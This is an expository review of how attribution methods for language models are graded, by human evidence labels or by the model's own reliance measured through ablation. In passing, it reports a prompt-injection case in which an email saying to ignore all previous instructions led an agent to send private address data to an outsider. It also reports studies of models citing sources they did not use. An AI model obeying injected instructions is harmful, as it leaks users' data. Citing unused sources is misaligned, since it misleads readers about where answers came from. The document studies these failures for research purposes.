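# Evaluating attribution methods by the model's own reliance instead of human labels

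## What attribution methods claim and how they have been graded

An attribution method traces one output of a machine-learning model back to parts of its input, either by scoring every part or by picking out a few as responsible. Here the model is usually a large language model that answers a question from a supplied text, called the context. Each unit of the context that can be deleted, usually a sentence, is called a source. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used such attributions to check whether a model's answers were accurate and to find instructions that an attacker had hidden in a web article. These uses require correct attributions. Researchers have graded attributions either by comparing the chosen sentences with sentences that people marked as evidence, or by deleting sentences and measuring how the answer changes.

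A small example shows why the sentences a model relies on can differ from the ones people label. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a large collection of questions about Wikipedia, includes a question with eight sentences of context. Sentences 1 to 3 are about an album by the band Malfunkshun, released after its singer, Andrew Wood, had died. Sentences 4 to 8 are about Wood's later band, Mother Love Bone, and according to sentence 7 he died days before its first album, "Apple", was due. The question is which earlier band this man had belonged to, and the answer is Malfunkshun.

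Suppose a model gives that answer, one attribution method highlights sentences 1, 2 and 7, and another highlights only sentence 1. We can't tell from the eight sentences alone which selection is accurate, even though the longer one looks better because it reads like a proof. The text names only three bands, the question rules out one of them, and a model that simply took the band from the opening sentence would also have been correct. If the model did that, the accurate selection is sentence 1 alone. The model may also have learned the fact in training and hardly used the text, in which case both methods are wrong.

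### The log-probability of a fixed answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $R = r_1, \ldots, r_n$, given context $C$ and question $Q$, is therefore a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}).$$

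An experimenter can take an answer the model gave earlier, hold it fixed, change the context, and measure the probability the model now assigns to the same tokens. This makes the effect of ablation, the removal of a source, measurable. If the model generated a new answer each time, the experimenter would see only whether it matched the old one and would miss small shifts in probability.

In an invented example, the answer "Malfunkshun" takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 when the model has the full text. Their product is 0.405, which has a natural logarithm of about −0.90. If deleting sentence 1 lowers the first token's probability to 0.02 and doesn't change the others, the log-probability drops by 3.22 to −4.12, meaning the answer is 25 times less likely.

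The same calculation works for one statement inside a longer answer if the sum covers only that statement's tokens and treats everything before them as given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that this can hide a statement's reliance on the context. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The second statement follows from the first, which stays in place during the ablation, so deleting the sentence with his birth date from the context may hardly affect the second statement.

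### Families of methods

The plainest method is leave-one-out. Delete one source, keep all the others, and take the drop in log-probability as that source's score:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(s_i) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s_i, Q).$$

Leave-one-out requires one run of the model per source, so long contexts need many runs. The HotpotQA contexts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled average 42 sentences, and the longest Wikipedia article in their tests has 872. The method can also miss redundant sources, because if two sentences state the same fact, deleting either one changes little.

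Surrogate methods repeatedly delete many randomly chosen sources at once and fit a simple model to the outcomes. LIME, originally a tool for explaining classifiers, fits a linear model with few non-zero weights and gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input. ContextCite applies the idea to generated text. In each ablation, it keeps or drops each sentence with probability one half and records the probability $p$ of the original answer. It then converts $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model can predict values outside the range from 0 to 1. Finally, it fits the model with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and uses the remaining weights as attribution scores. In one of the paper's examples, 32 ablations suffice for a context of 98 sentences. But the method assumes that the effects of sources roughly add up, and Cohen-Wang and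 colleagues expect this assumption to fail where many sources repeat the same information.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the log-probability of the answer when only the sources in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ sources in all, source $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

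where $N$ is the set of all sources. In words, this is the average difference that the source makes when sources join the context in random order. An exact computation needs every subset, which for 42 sentences means over four trillion runs, so in practice people estimate. Kernel SHAP does so with a regression of the LIME type, weighted most heavily towards ablations that remove almost nothing or almost everything.

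Gradient methods compute, without removing anything, how fast the log-probability would change under a tiny change to the numbers that represent each token in the network, and then combine the results for the tokens of a sentence. One variant, Integrated Gradients, adds up these rates along a straight line from a neutral reference input to the real one. Attention methods take the weights the network uses to mix information between tokens and sum those that link the answer to a given sentence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) warns against taking such weights as explanations. After some mixing, the representation at one word's position also holds information from other words, so a weight on that position does not apply to that word alone.

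Finally, one can prompt or train the model itself to cite. In *Contributive Attribution for Question Answering via Tree-based Context Pruning*, Pirenne, Lambrechts and colleagues name two systems trained to do this: GopherCite, which produces exact quotations, and SelfCite, which uses probability drops as its training signal. They object that this approach requires trusting the model being examined.

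These methods disagree in practice, even when all of them work by ablation. Pirenne and colleagues show the top five sentences from three methods for a HotpotQA question about a Juilliard-trained actor, nominated for a Golden Globe, who appeared in the 1986 film *Children of a Lesser God*. The model correctly answered William Hurt. The dataset lists five supporting sentences, and ContextCite ranks four of them in its top five. TreeFinder, Pirenne and colleagues' own method, which narrows the context from large chunks down to sentences, finds three and fills the remaining places with sentences about Tom Cruise. TracLLM, which also searches from chunks to sentences, finds two. None of the three includes the sentence about Hurt's Golden Globe nomination. The answers being explained differed slightly in wording, which may account for part of the disagreement, and Pirenne and colleagues regard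 all three selections as aligned with the human evidence. A reader would reject the Cruise sentences at once, but cannot see whether the probability of the model's answer depended on them.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind attribution scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, what input the real one is compared with, and which perturbations count as nearby. They conclude that asking which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That seems right when nobody has said what the scores are for, but once someone specifies the quantity a score should track, a method can get it wrong.

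### What an attribution could be right about

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. As an example of plausible but unfaithful explanations, they describe training one network on explanations that people wrote, so that it produces a paragraph of reasons for each of another network's decisions. The paragraphs will sound good because they imitate people, but nothing in the training ties them to what the other network did. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they also note that an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was correct.

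Faithfulness is the harder of the two to measure. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers do not observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies such as ablation. Each proxy makes its own assumptions, and results can vary across tasks and models.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two research communities used the word "attribution" for different things. A corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that supports it. The test might be whether the statement appears in the source word for word, paraphrases it, or follows from it. The test doesn't involve the model, so the same sources would corroborate the statement if a different model had produced it.

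A contributive attribution links a statement to a source that helped produce it. The test is counterfactual, comparing what happened with what would have happened without the source. Worledge and colleagues define this for training data, so they compare the model with one trained without the document. In an appendix, they suggest a version for supplied text, which considers what the output would have been if the source had not been in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues build on that version.

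Corroborative and contributive attribution can each identify a source that the other does not. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a contributive method should identify the misread sentence, even though there may be no source that corroborates the statement. If a model learned a fact during training, a sentence in the context can fully support the answer while having contributed almost nothing to it.

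A model's own citations are harder to classify. Worledge and colleagues list GopherCite among corroborative systems because its quotations have to support the answer. Pirenne and colleagues discuss it under contributive attribution, treating its quotations as the model's account of what it used. The label depends on how one interprets the quotation, and nothing in the quotation shows which interpretation is correct.

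The contributive test can also look at either the probability of the original wording or the meaning of the new output. Worledge and colleagues use the question of the moon's diameter, with the answer "3,475 kilometers". If removing a source changes the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed and the source contributed. If the answer becomes "3,475,000 meters", the claim is the same. A drop in log-probability does not distinguish these cases, because it depends on the exact wording. Most of the work on supplied texts uses log-probabilities anyway, presumably because they take little compute and don't require judging meaning.

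### Grading against human labels

A human label marks a piece of text that a person judged to be evidence for an answer. For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues brought together seven datasets with such labels, which they call rationales.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | What people marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Does a medical trial report that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome? | 4,761 | Text supporting the finding |
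| BoolQ | Yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles | 3,583 | Text that answers the question |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 774 | Phrases that show the sentiment |
| FEVER | Do the documents support or refute a claim? | 327 | Evidence for the verdict |
| MultiRC | Is a proposed answer to a reading question true? | 303 | Sentences the question depends on |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice common sense | 28 | Words in the question that justify the answer |
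| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail, contradict or leave open another? | 16 | Words in either sentence, under rules that vary with the verdict |

The annotation instructions affect which words people highlight. In e-SNLI, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence if the pair was neutral, but had to highlight words in both sentences if it was a contradiction. According to *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), crowd workers for CoS-E highlighted words that justify the correct answer, which may differ from the answer a model chose.

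DeYoung and colleagues also distinguish sufficient marks, which cover enough evidence to reach the answer, from comprehensive marks, which cover all of it. Most of the original annotations for long documents were only sufficient, so the team collected comprehensive ones for part of the test data and hired medical doctors for the trial reports. Where the marks are incomplete, a method can lose points for finding good evidence that nobody marked.

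Methods are then graded by how much their output overlaps with the text people marked. For methods that select text, ERASER counts a selected span as matching a marked span if the two share more than half of the tokens they cover together. It also computes precision (the share of selected tokens that people marked), recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. For methods that score every token, it varies the cut-off for selecting tokens and computes the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. DeYoung and colleagues state that this agreement assesses plausibility and does not establish that the model relied on the marked text. To assess reliance, they added separate measures that delete the selected text or keep only that text.

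HotpotQA is closer to the setting where a model is given a text. Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, most of them joined by a hyperlink, and asked for a question that needs both. The workers also supplied the answer and the sentences they used to reach it, called "supporting facts", for a total of 112,779 examples. In the version most relevant here, the two original paragraphs are mixed in random order with eight distractors retrieved by keyword search. Yang and colleagues wanted to record the text from which an answer actually derives, but the supporting facts record the sentences from which the worker derived it.

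For the question about Andrew Wood's earlier band, the supporting facts are sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. Counting by sentence, the method that highlighted 1, 2 and 7 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, for an F1 of 0.75. The method that highlighted only sentence 1 has an F1 of 0.33. The crowd workers chose these labels before any model read the text, so the two scores are the same for every model that answers "Malfunkshun". They would be the same even for a model that used only the opening sentence to get the name.

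## Why the model's reliance might replace human labels

Pirenne and colleagues compared TreeFinder with ContextCite and TracLLM without using any human labels. They expected readers to find this surprising and explained that Pirenne and colleagues' choice "is intended since the goal is to identify the sentences M relies on", where M is the model. The argument behind that remark has four premises:

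1. An attribution is a claim about the model.
2. Human labels record what supports the answer.
3. What supports an answer and what the model relied on differ often enough to matter.
4. An experimenter can measure reliance by intervening on the text.

If all four claims are true, human labels test the wrong thing and a better test exists. But the claims are not equally well supported. Whether an attribution is about the model is partly a matter of definition, and there is only limited evidence on how often support and reliance differ.

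### Whether an attribution is a claim about the model

For contributive attributions, the model's reliance is the right standard by definition, because these attributions concern whether a source caused a statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) distinguishes this from whether the source could support the statement.

It is less clear whether the model's reliance can replace human labels for the citations that a chatbot prints beside its answers, because a reader may follow one only to check a fact. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. This definition covers both what the document says and how the model used it. If a model misreads a sentence and cites it, the citation is unfaithful because the sentence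 doesn't support the statement, but a contributive method should still return that sentence because it influenced the output. The case for dropping labels therefore applies to methods that explain a model's output, but only to the causal part of evaluating a citation.

### What human labels record

According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, grading explanations against human evidence assumes that a model which predicts accurately did so for the intended reason. If that were true, a human's mark on a supporting sentence would also show what the model used. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee this, as the Malfunkshun question showed. *QUACKIE* (2020), which proposes a task whose correct explanations need no annotators, goes further and describes all grading against human labels as biased towards plausibility by construction.

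The kind of task also affects how misleading marks can be. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that marks tend to be redundant when people classify a single text, and to depend on one another when people check a document against a query. In a film review, someone might highlight five phrases of praise, any one of which is enough to show that the review is positive. If a model used only one of them, an accurate attribution would have a recall of 0.2 against those marks.

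Still, what people record depends on what a researcher asks for. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act in several steps using tools and stored memories. They asked five annotators to pick the sentences most likely to have contributed to an agent's final action, and kept only the sentences that all five picked. These labels are guesses about what the agent relied on. In one case, an email contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions, and the agent sent private address data to an outsider. The instruction doesn't justify that action, but any annotator would identify it as the cause.

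Qian and colleagues then checked whether a method's top-ranked sentences included at least one that the annotators had agreed on. Their own score adds the fall in log-probability when a sentence is removed to the log-probability, relative to the full text, when only that sentence remains. The top sentence by this score was one the annotators had agreed on 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. When the top three sentences were counted, the rate was 100% for their score and 93.75% for the other two methods.

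These numbers come from eight runs of a single model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the researchers designed seven of the eight cases themselves. All the rates are multiples of one sixteenth, so the lead at the top rank probably amounts to two hits. The study shows that people can often guess what drove a model when the cause is conspicuous, but it can't show that they would guess as well when a model takes a shortcut no reader would think of.

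### How often support and reliance differ

Wallat and colleagues tested for what they call post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then cites whatever document seems to fit. They used Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents and cite them. For each of 1,444 real user questions, search software chose five Wikipedia passages of about 100 tokens, and the model wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it onto the end of a different document, and ran the model again. A model that cites documents for their content should ignore the added statement, because a bare phrase at the end of an unrelated passage isn't evidence for anything.

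When the researchers pasted the statement into a random document, Command-R+ cited that document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents that it had cited for something else. The 936 cases appear to be those, out of 1,344 attempts, in which the new answer repeated the old statement.

The study did not test how often the model would have cited the passage without the pasted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added this control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents trained from it. When they put an unrelated passage into the context without pasting any words into it, the models cited it in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%), so the pasted words cause nearly all of the effect. On Wallat and colleagues' question set, the base model cited a random passage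 with four pasted words 10.8% of the time, close to the original 12%.

The two higher figures from Command-R+ are less certain. For retrieved but uncited passages, Khan and Bhuyan measured 14.0%, compared with 57% in the original study, but the studies differ in the model, the choice of words and the answers they count. For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, they found that counting any citation of the document gives a control rate of 100% even with no pasting, because the researchers selected documents that the model was already citing.

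In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The answer stayed essentially the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

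Matching words can evidently determine which document a model cites, but this doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have read the name in the article and attached the wrong citation number, or remembered the name from training. It may even have copied the name from the plot summary, which now contained it. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model cited a source it had not used, but the experiment did not test whether removing the source changed the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their own test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches the answer.

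The 12% is the success rate of a deliberate lure, not the share of ordinary citations that misreport their source. The other 88% of cases aren't necessarily faithful, because a model that answered from memory and then cited the right document would pass the test. Neither experiment compares human labels with reliance, but they do undermine the idea that researchers could trust the model's own citations without measuring reliance.

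A document can support a model's answer even if the model did not rely on it. Wallat and colleagues imagine asking for the capital of Germany, with one document stating that it is Berlin and another praising Berlin's nightlife. An annotator would mark the document that states the fact. A model could answer "Berlin" from memory and cite the same document, producing the same output as a model that got the answer from it. If the model made no use of either document, deleting them would not change the probability of "Berlin". The accurate attribution would then be an empty set, which scores zero against the human label.

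van Dort and Heuss found signs inside a network that citing and answering can be separate processes. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured how strongly the model favoured opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. Signals at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, apparently because they registered that the name had already appeared in the document. Signals at the answer word were not among the most decisive. van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may cite by matching names while it works out the answer separately. The experiment covers one small model and very short documents, so it shows that such a split is possible and leaves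 open how common it is.

The most direct comparison of human labels with reliance is in an appendix by Pirenne and colleagues, who used LooGLE, a collection of questions about long documents. They deleted 8,000-character chunks and measured how the probability of the answer changed. When the evidence for a question was close together, deleting a chunk with human-marked evidence pushed the probability towards zero, while deleting other chunks changed it little. When the evidence was spread out, deleting either kind of chunk had little effect. Pirenne and colleagues suggest that the model had missed the marked sentences. It may instead have found the same facts elsewhere in the document or known them already. In any of these cases, the labels did not identify what the answer depended on.

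On single pages, the model's reliance and human labels agree far more often. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) contains 295,554 questions and answers about images of document pages, each with the region of the page that contains the evidence. A program chose most of the regions by covering one paragraph, table or picture at a time and computing the leave-one-out score per answer token. To check the method, three annotators marked the evidence in samples of 100 examples from each source collection. The chosen region matched a human one in 20% to 95% of examples, depending on the collection and the scoring model. After the researchers discarded examples with a low score or a close runner-up, agreement rose above 95% on some collections.

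That is good evidence that support and reliance often coincide when a page has one clear piece of evidence. But the discarded examples include those where the answer appears in several places, the evidence is scattered, or the model could answer almost as well without the page. Those are the cases where labels would be expected to fail. The premise that the difference between them matters therefore looks sound for long documents and for facts the model may already have learned, but weak for a simple lookup on one page.

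### Whether intervention can measure reliance

van Dort and Heuss object that nobody can observe faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone, because the same text can come from a document or from memory. For a single run they are right. An experimenter who deletes the document and scores the same answer again learns more. If the probability of "Berlin" collapses, the answer depended on the document.

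If the answer's probability stays high without the document, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have read the answer there but been able to recall it anyway. The measurement doesn't distinguish between the two. Supporters of ablation can reply that they mean counterfactual reliance, or how much less probable the answer would have been without the source. This is measurable, but it is narrower than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg defined it, which concerns how the model actually reached its output.

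De Grandis and colleagues tested their evidence regions with interventions of this kind. For 1,600 examples, they changed each page in three ways and recorded the resulting change in the answer's average log-probability per token. They tested both Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model that selected the regions, and InternVL2.5-8B, which was not involved in selecting them.

| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
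|---|---|---|
| Cover everything except the evidence | +0.061 | +0.107 |
| Cover only the evidence | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| Cover a random region of the same size | −0.232 | −0.178 |
| Examples in which covering the evidence made the answer less likely | 98.8% | 88.9% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a change of −0.914 means that a typical answer token is about 40% as likely as before. When only the evidence is visible, the answer is slightly more likely than with the full page. De Grandis and colleagues conclude that the regions are both sufficient and necessary for the answer.

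The InternVL2.5-8B results are more convincing because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was used to select regions that had a large effect when covered. They support the conclusion on average, although covering the evidence did not make the answer less likely in about one example in nine. Covering random regions also has an effect, about a quarter as large as covering the evidence. Some of these regions may contain useful text, but part of the drop may come from damage to the page, so ablation may not measure reliance properly.

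With that reservation, intervention can measure how much a model relies on particular words, which human labels cannot. Researchers can also use it to test whether the model relies on the words that people marked. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) masks those words and measures the change in the model's prediction, using a greedily chosen set of words for comparison.

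### What human labels are still needed for

Human labels are still useful when the question is whether an answer is justified, because that depends on whether the cited text supports it. Suppose someone asks a medical system about an interaction between two drugs, and the system recalls the answer from training and cites a document that happens to confirm it. This is van Dort and Heuss's example of a correct but unfaithful citation. A doctor who wants to know whether the interaction is real still needs the confirming document, and it matters little to her whether it influenced the model. Measuring the model's probabilities cannot replace a judgement of what the text says, because a model may rely heavily on a sentence that gives it no good reason for its answer.

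Human labels are also needed to check whether a model is right for the right reasons. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, uses them for this purpose because a model can predict correctly from accidental patterns in its training data. It also argues against calling agreement with these labels "accuracy", since they may reflect people's reasoning rather than the model's.

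The check works only if the attribution is reliable. If a method returns sentences that nobody marked, either the model used poor evidence or the method misidentified what the model used, and we can't tell which from the labels alone. A researcher who has already tested the method against the model's reliance can treat the disagreement as information about the model. Pirenne and colleagues value both kinds of attribution for this reason, and treat the overlap between them as an indicator of whether the model is correct.

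Human labels also have practical advantages. Once a dataset is public, anyone can inspect its labels, dispute them, and reuse them without running the original model. The labels also stay the same when a new model appears, so results from different years share a standard, even if that standard measures plausibility rather than the model's reliance.

### One model, one prompt, one answer

A reference set built from reliance, by contrast, is specific to the model whose probabilities the researcher measured. For the Malfunkshun question, a model that took the name from the text would have one reference set, and a model that recalled it from training would have a different one, perhaps empty.

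Van Dort and Heuss note that the prompt's wording also affects both whether the model answers correctly and how readily it cites. Different models give different answers, or none. In Khan and Bhuyan's experiments, the four models declined to answer between 15% and 52% of questions, and they each produced between 281 and 387 usable statements from the same 499 questions in one collection. So even with the same prompt and passages, the averages for two models cover different statements.

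Differences in what models learned in training also distort the scores. Suppose two models each give an answer a log-probability of −0.1 with the full text. Without the text, this falls to −6.0 for the first model but only to −0.3 for the second, which learned the fact in training. If an attribution method picks useless sentences, giving a model only those sentences is about the same as giving it no text, so the log-probability drops by about 5.9 for the first model and 0.2 for the second. The method looks much better on the second model, though its choices are equally bad.

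Researchers can still compare methods fairly by holding the model, the prompt and the answers fixed. They can then repeat the comparison on other models to see whether the same method performs best, without comparing raw scores across models. Pirenne and colleagues had time and computing power for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, and warn that their findings may not generalise to others.

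## Necessity, sufficiency and the smallest set of evidence

To grade attribution methods by a model's reliance on its sources, a researcher has to say which set of sources counts as correct for a given model, prompt and answer. Pirenne and colleagues set three requirements. The chosen sources should be sufficient, so that the model assigns the answer about the same probability given them alone as given the whole text. They should be necessary, so that the rest of the text doesn't raise the answer's probability without them. The set should also be as small as possible.

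Write $A$ for the answer, $Q$ for the question, $C$ for the context and $r$ for a candidate set of sources. Two differences in log-probability express how far $r$ falls short:

$$\text{sufficiency gap} = \log P(A \mid Q, C) - \log P(A \mid Q, r)$$

$$\text{necessity gap} = \log P(A \mid Q, C \setminus r) - \log P(A \mid Q, \emptyset)$$

Lower is better for both. The necessity condition is demanding: it isn't enough that removing $r$ does some damage. The answer's log-probability has to fall all the way to its level with no text. The ideal reference set is then the smallest $r$ that keeps both gaps within a tolerance:

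$$\min_{r \subseteq C} |r| \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{sufficiency gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{suf}} \ \text{ and } \ \text{necessity gap} \le \varepsilon_{\text{nec}}.$$

The definition needs the tolerances to be useful. If both gaps had to be exactly zero, the whole context would always qualify, because the sufficiency gap would compare the full text with itself and the necessity gap would compare no text with no text. In practice, no smaller set would qualify, because leaving out even an irrelevant sentence shifts the model's probabilities slightly.

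The empty set can also be the correct answer, for example when a model can name the capital of Germany without the text. Both of the empty set's gaps equal the difference between the log-probability with the full text and with no text, so it qualifies whenever that difference is within the tolerances.

### One score for both conditions

Pirenne and colleagues combine the two gaps into a single score, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 on necessity:

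$$a(r) = \alpha\,[\log P(A \mid Q, C \setminus r) - \log P(A \mid Q, \emptyset)] + (1-\alpha)\,[\log P(A \mid Q, C) - \log P(A \mid Q, r)].$$

Lower scores are again better. The full context scores 0 at any weight, so the score does not reward smaller sets and is useful only for comparing sets of the same size. Pirenne and colleagues compare groups of one to five sentences.

The formula is easier to read with $v(S)$ for the log-probability of the answer given only the sources in $S$, as in the Shapley formula. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it becomes

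$$a(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C \setminus r) - v(r)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[v(C) - v(\emptyset)].$$

The second bracket is the same for every $r$, so with equal weights the ranking of sets depends only on $v(C \setminus r) - v(r)$, the answer's log-probability given the text without $r$ minus its log-probability given $r$ alone. A set with a sufficiency gap of 3 and a necessity gap of 0 therefore ties with a set whose gaps are 0 and 3, although the first does not support the answer on its own and the second leaves plenty of support outside it.

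### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose a context has three sentences. Sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ each state the fact that answers the question, and $s_3$ is irrelevant. The model gives the answer a log-probability of −6 when its input contains neither $s_1$ nor $s_2$, −0.2 when it contains one and −0.1 when it contains both.

| Set $r$ | $v(r)$ | $v(C \setminus r)$ | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | $a(r)$ at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
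|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{s_1\}$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 2.95 |
| $\{s_3\}$ | −6 | −0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| $\{s_1, s_3\}$ | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 2.95 |
| $\{s_1, s_2\}$ | −0.1 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leave-one-out score of $s_1$ is 0.1, close to the irrelevant sentence's score of 0, because $s_2$ still supports the answer when $s_1$ is removed. Yet $s_1$ alone makes the answer about 330 times more likely than no text does. The combined score clearly separates $s_1$ from the irrelevant sentence, and it picks out the pair that contains both copies.

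Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call such an input overdetermined. Their example is the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where deleting any one adjective cannot change a classifier's prediction. They raise this example as a possible objection to a test that removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the prediction changes.

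*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) traces both concepts to work in the philosophy of causation by Mackie, Lewis, and Halpern and Pearl. It describes "but-for" causes, those without which the effect would not have happened, as similar to necessary causes. Sentence $s_1$ is nearly sufficient for the answer but is not a but-for cause of it. A method that looks only for but-for causes would rate both copies as unimportant.

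The example assumes that a second copy makes the answer slightly more likely. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) raises the same possibility for retrieved documents. It describes an experiment, CUE-R, in which a verbatim duplicate left overall correctness unchanged but shifted the model's internal attribution.

### What earlier measures reward

DeYoung and colleagues had already defined two closely related measures for ERASER, using the plain probability $p$ of the class that a classifier predicted:

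$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(C) - p(C \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(C) - p(r).$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, since removing the right evidence should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency should be low, which is confusing because a low value means the evidence *is* sufficient. If comprehensiveness used log probabilities instead of probabilities, it would equal $v(C) - v(\emptyset)$ minus the necessity gap. For a given question, it would therefore rank sets in the reverse order of the necessity gap.

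Using logarithms changes which differences are large. A fall in probability from 0.0025 to 0.0001 is negligible in ERASER's units but is a drop of 3.2 in log-probability.

Many methods score every token but don't specify how many belong in the set. For these, DeYoung and colleagues either take as many top-scoring tokens as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results from taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The first option still uses human labels to choose the size of the set, even though the test measures the model's reliance.

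The two kinds of grading can favour different methods. On movie reviews, LIME did better than attention weights on both comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, higher is better) and sufficiency (0.093 against 0.097, lower is better). But attention weights agreed better with the human marks, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME. The difference in sufficiency is tiny, so LIME's advantage here is mostly in comprehensiveness.

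Zhou and Shah subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get one number. The full-text probability cancels, leaving $p(r) - p(C \setminus r)$, and they average this difference over every cut-off in a ranking of words. Apart from the averaging and the lack of a logarithm, this is the combined score at $\alpha = 0.5$ with its sign reversed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade ContextCite in two other ways. Their top-$k$ log-probability drop removes the $k$ sources that a method scores highest and measures the damage:

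$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = v(C) - v(C \setminus \text{top-}k).$$

Higher scores are better. The score measures only necessity, so a method gets no credit for finding sources that would support the answer by themselves. For $k = 1$, leave-one-out gets the best possible score by construction.

Redundancy can make that optimum a poor guide. Suppose the example also contains a sentence $s_4$ that raises the log-probability by 0.3 whatever else is present, and the full text still gives −0.1. A method that ranks $s_4$ first gets a top-1 drop of 0.3, and one that ranks $s_1$ first gets 0.1. The order reverses at $k = 2$, where removing $s_1$ and $s_2$ lowers the log-probability by 5.9, while removing $s_4$ and $s_1$ lowers it by 0.4.

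The linear datamodeling score tests all of a method's scores together. The researcher removes random subsets of the sources and records the probability of the original answer after each removal. The method's prediction for each case is the sum of its scores for the remaining sources. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded probabilities, which is 1 if both rank the cases in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. A method does well if it predicts the effects of arbitrary combinations of sources, even if it doesn't identify any small set of evidence.

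In the example with $s_4$, no method can reach 1 over all possible ablations. Sentence $s_2$ alone gives −0.5 and $s_4$ alone gives −6, so $s_2$ must have the higher score. But $s_1$ with $s_4$ gives −0.2 and $s_1$ with $s_2$ gives −0.4, so $s_4$ must have the higher score, and a sum of fixed scores can't satisfy both conditions.

| Measure | Formula | Better | What earns a good value |
|---|---|---|---|
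| Sufficiency gap | $v(C) - v(r)$ | Lower | The set supports the answer alone |
| Necessity gap | $v(C \setminus r) - v(\emptyset)$ | Lower | Nothing outside the set supports the answer |
| Comprehensiveness | $p(C) - p(C \setminus r)$ | Higher | Removing the set hurts |
| ERASER's sufficiency | $p(C) - p(r)$ | Lower | The set supports the prediction alone |
| Top-$k$ drop | $v(C) - v(C \setminus \text{top-}k)$ | Higher | Removing the top $k$ sources together hurts |
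| Linear datamodeling score | Rank correlation of predicted and actual effects | Higher | Scores predict random ablations |

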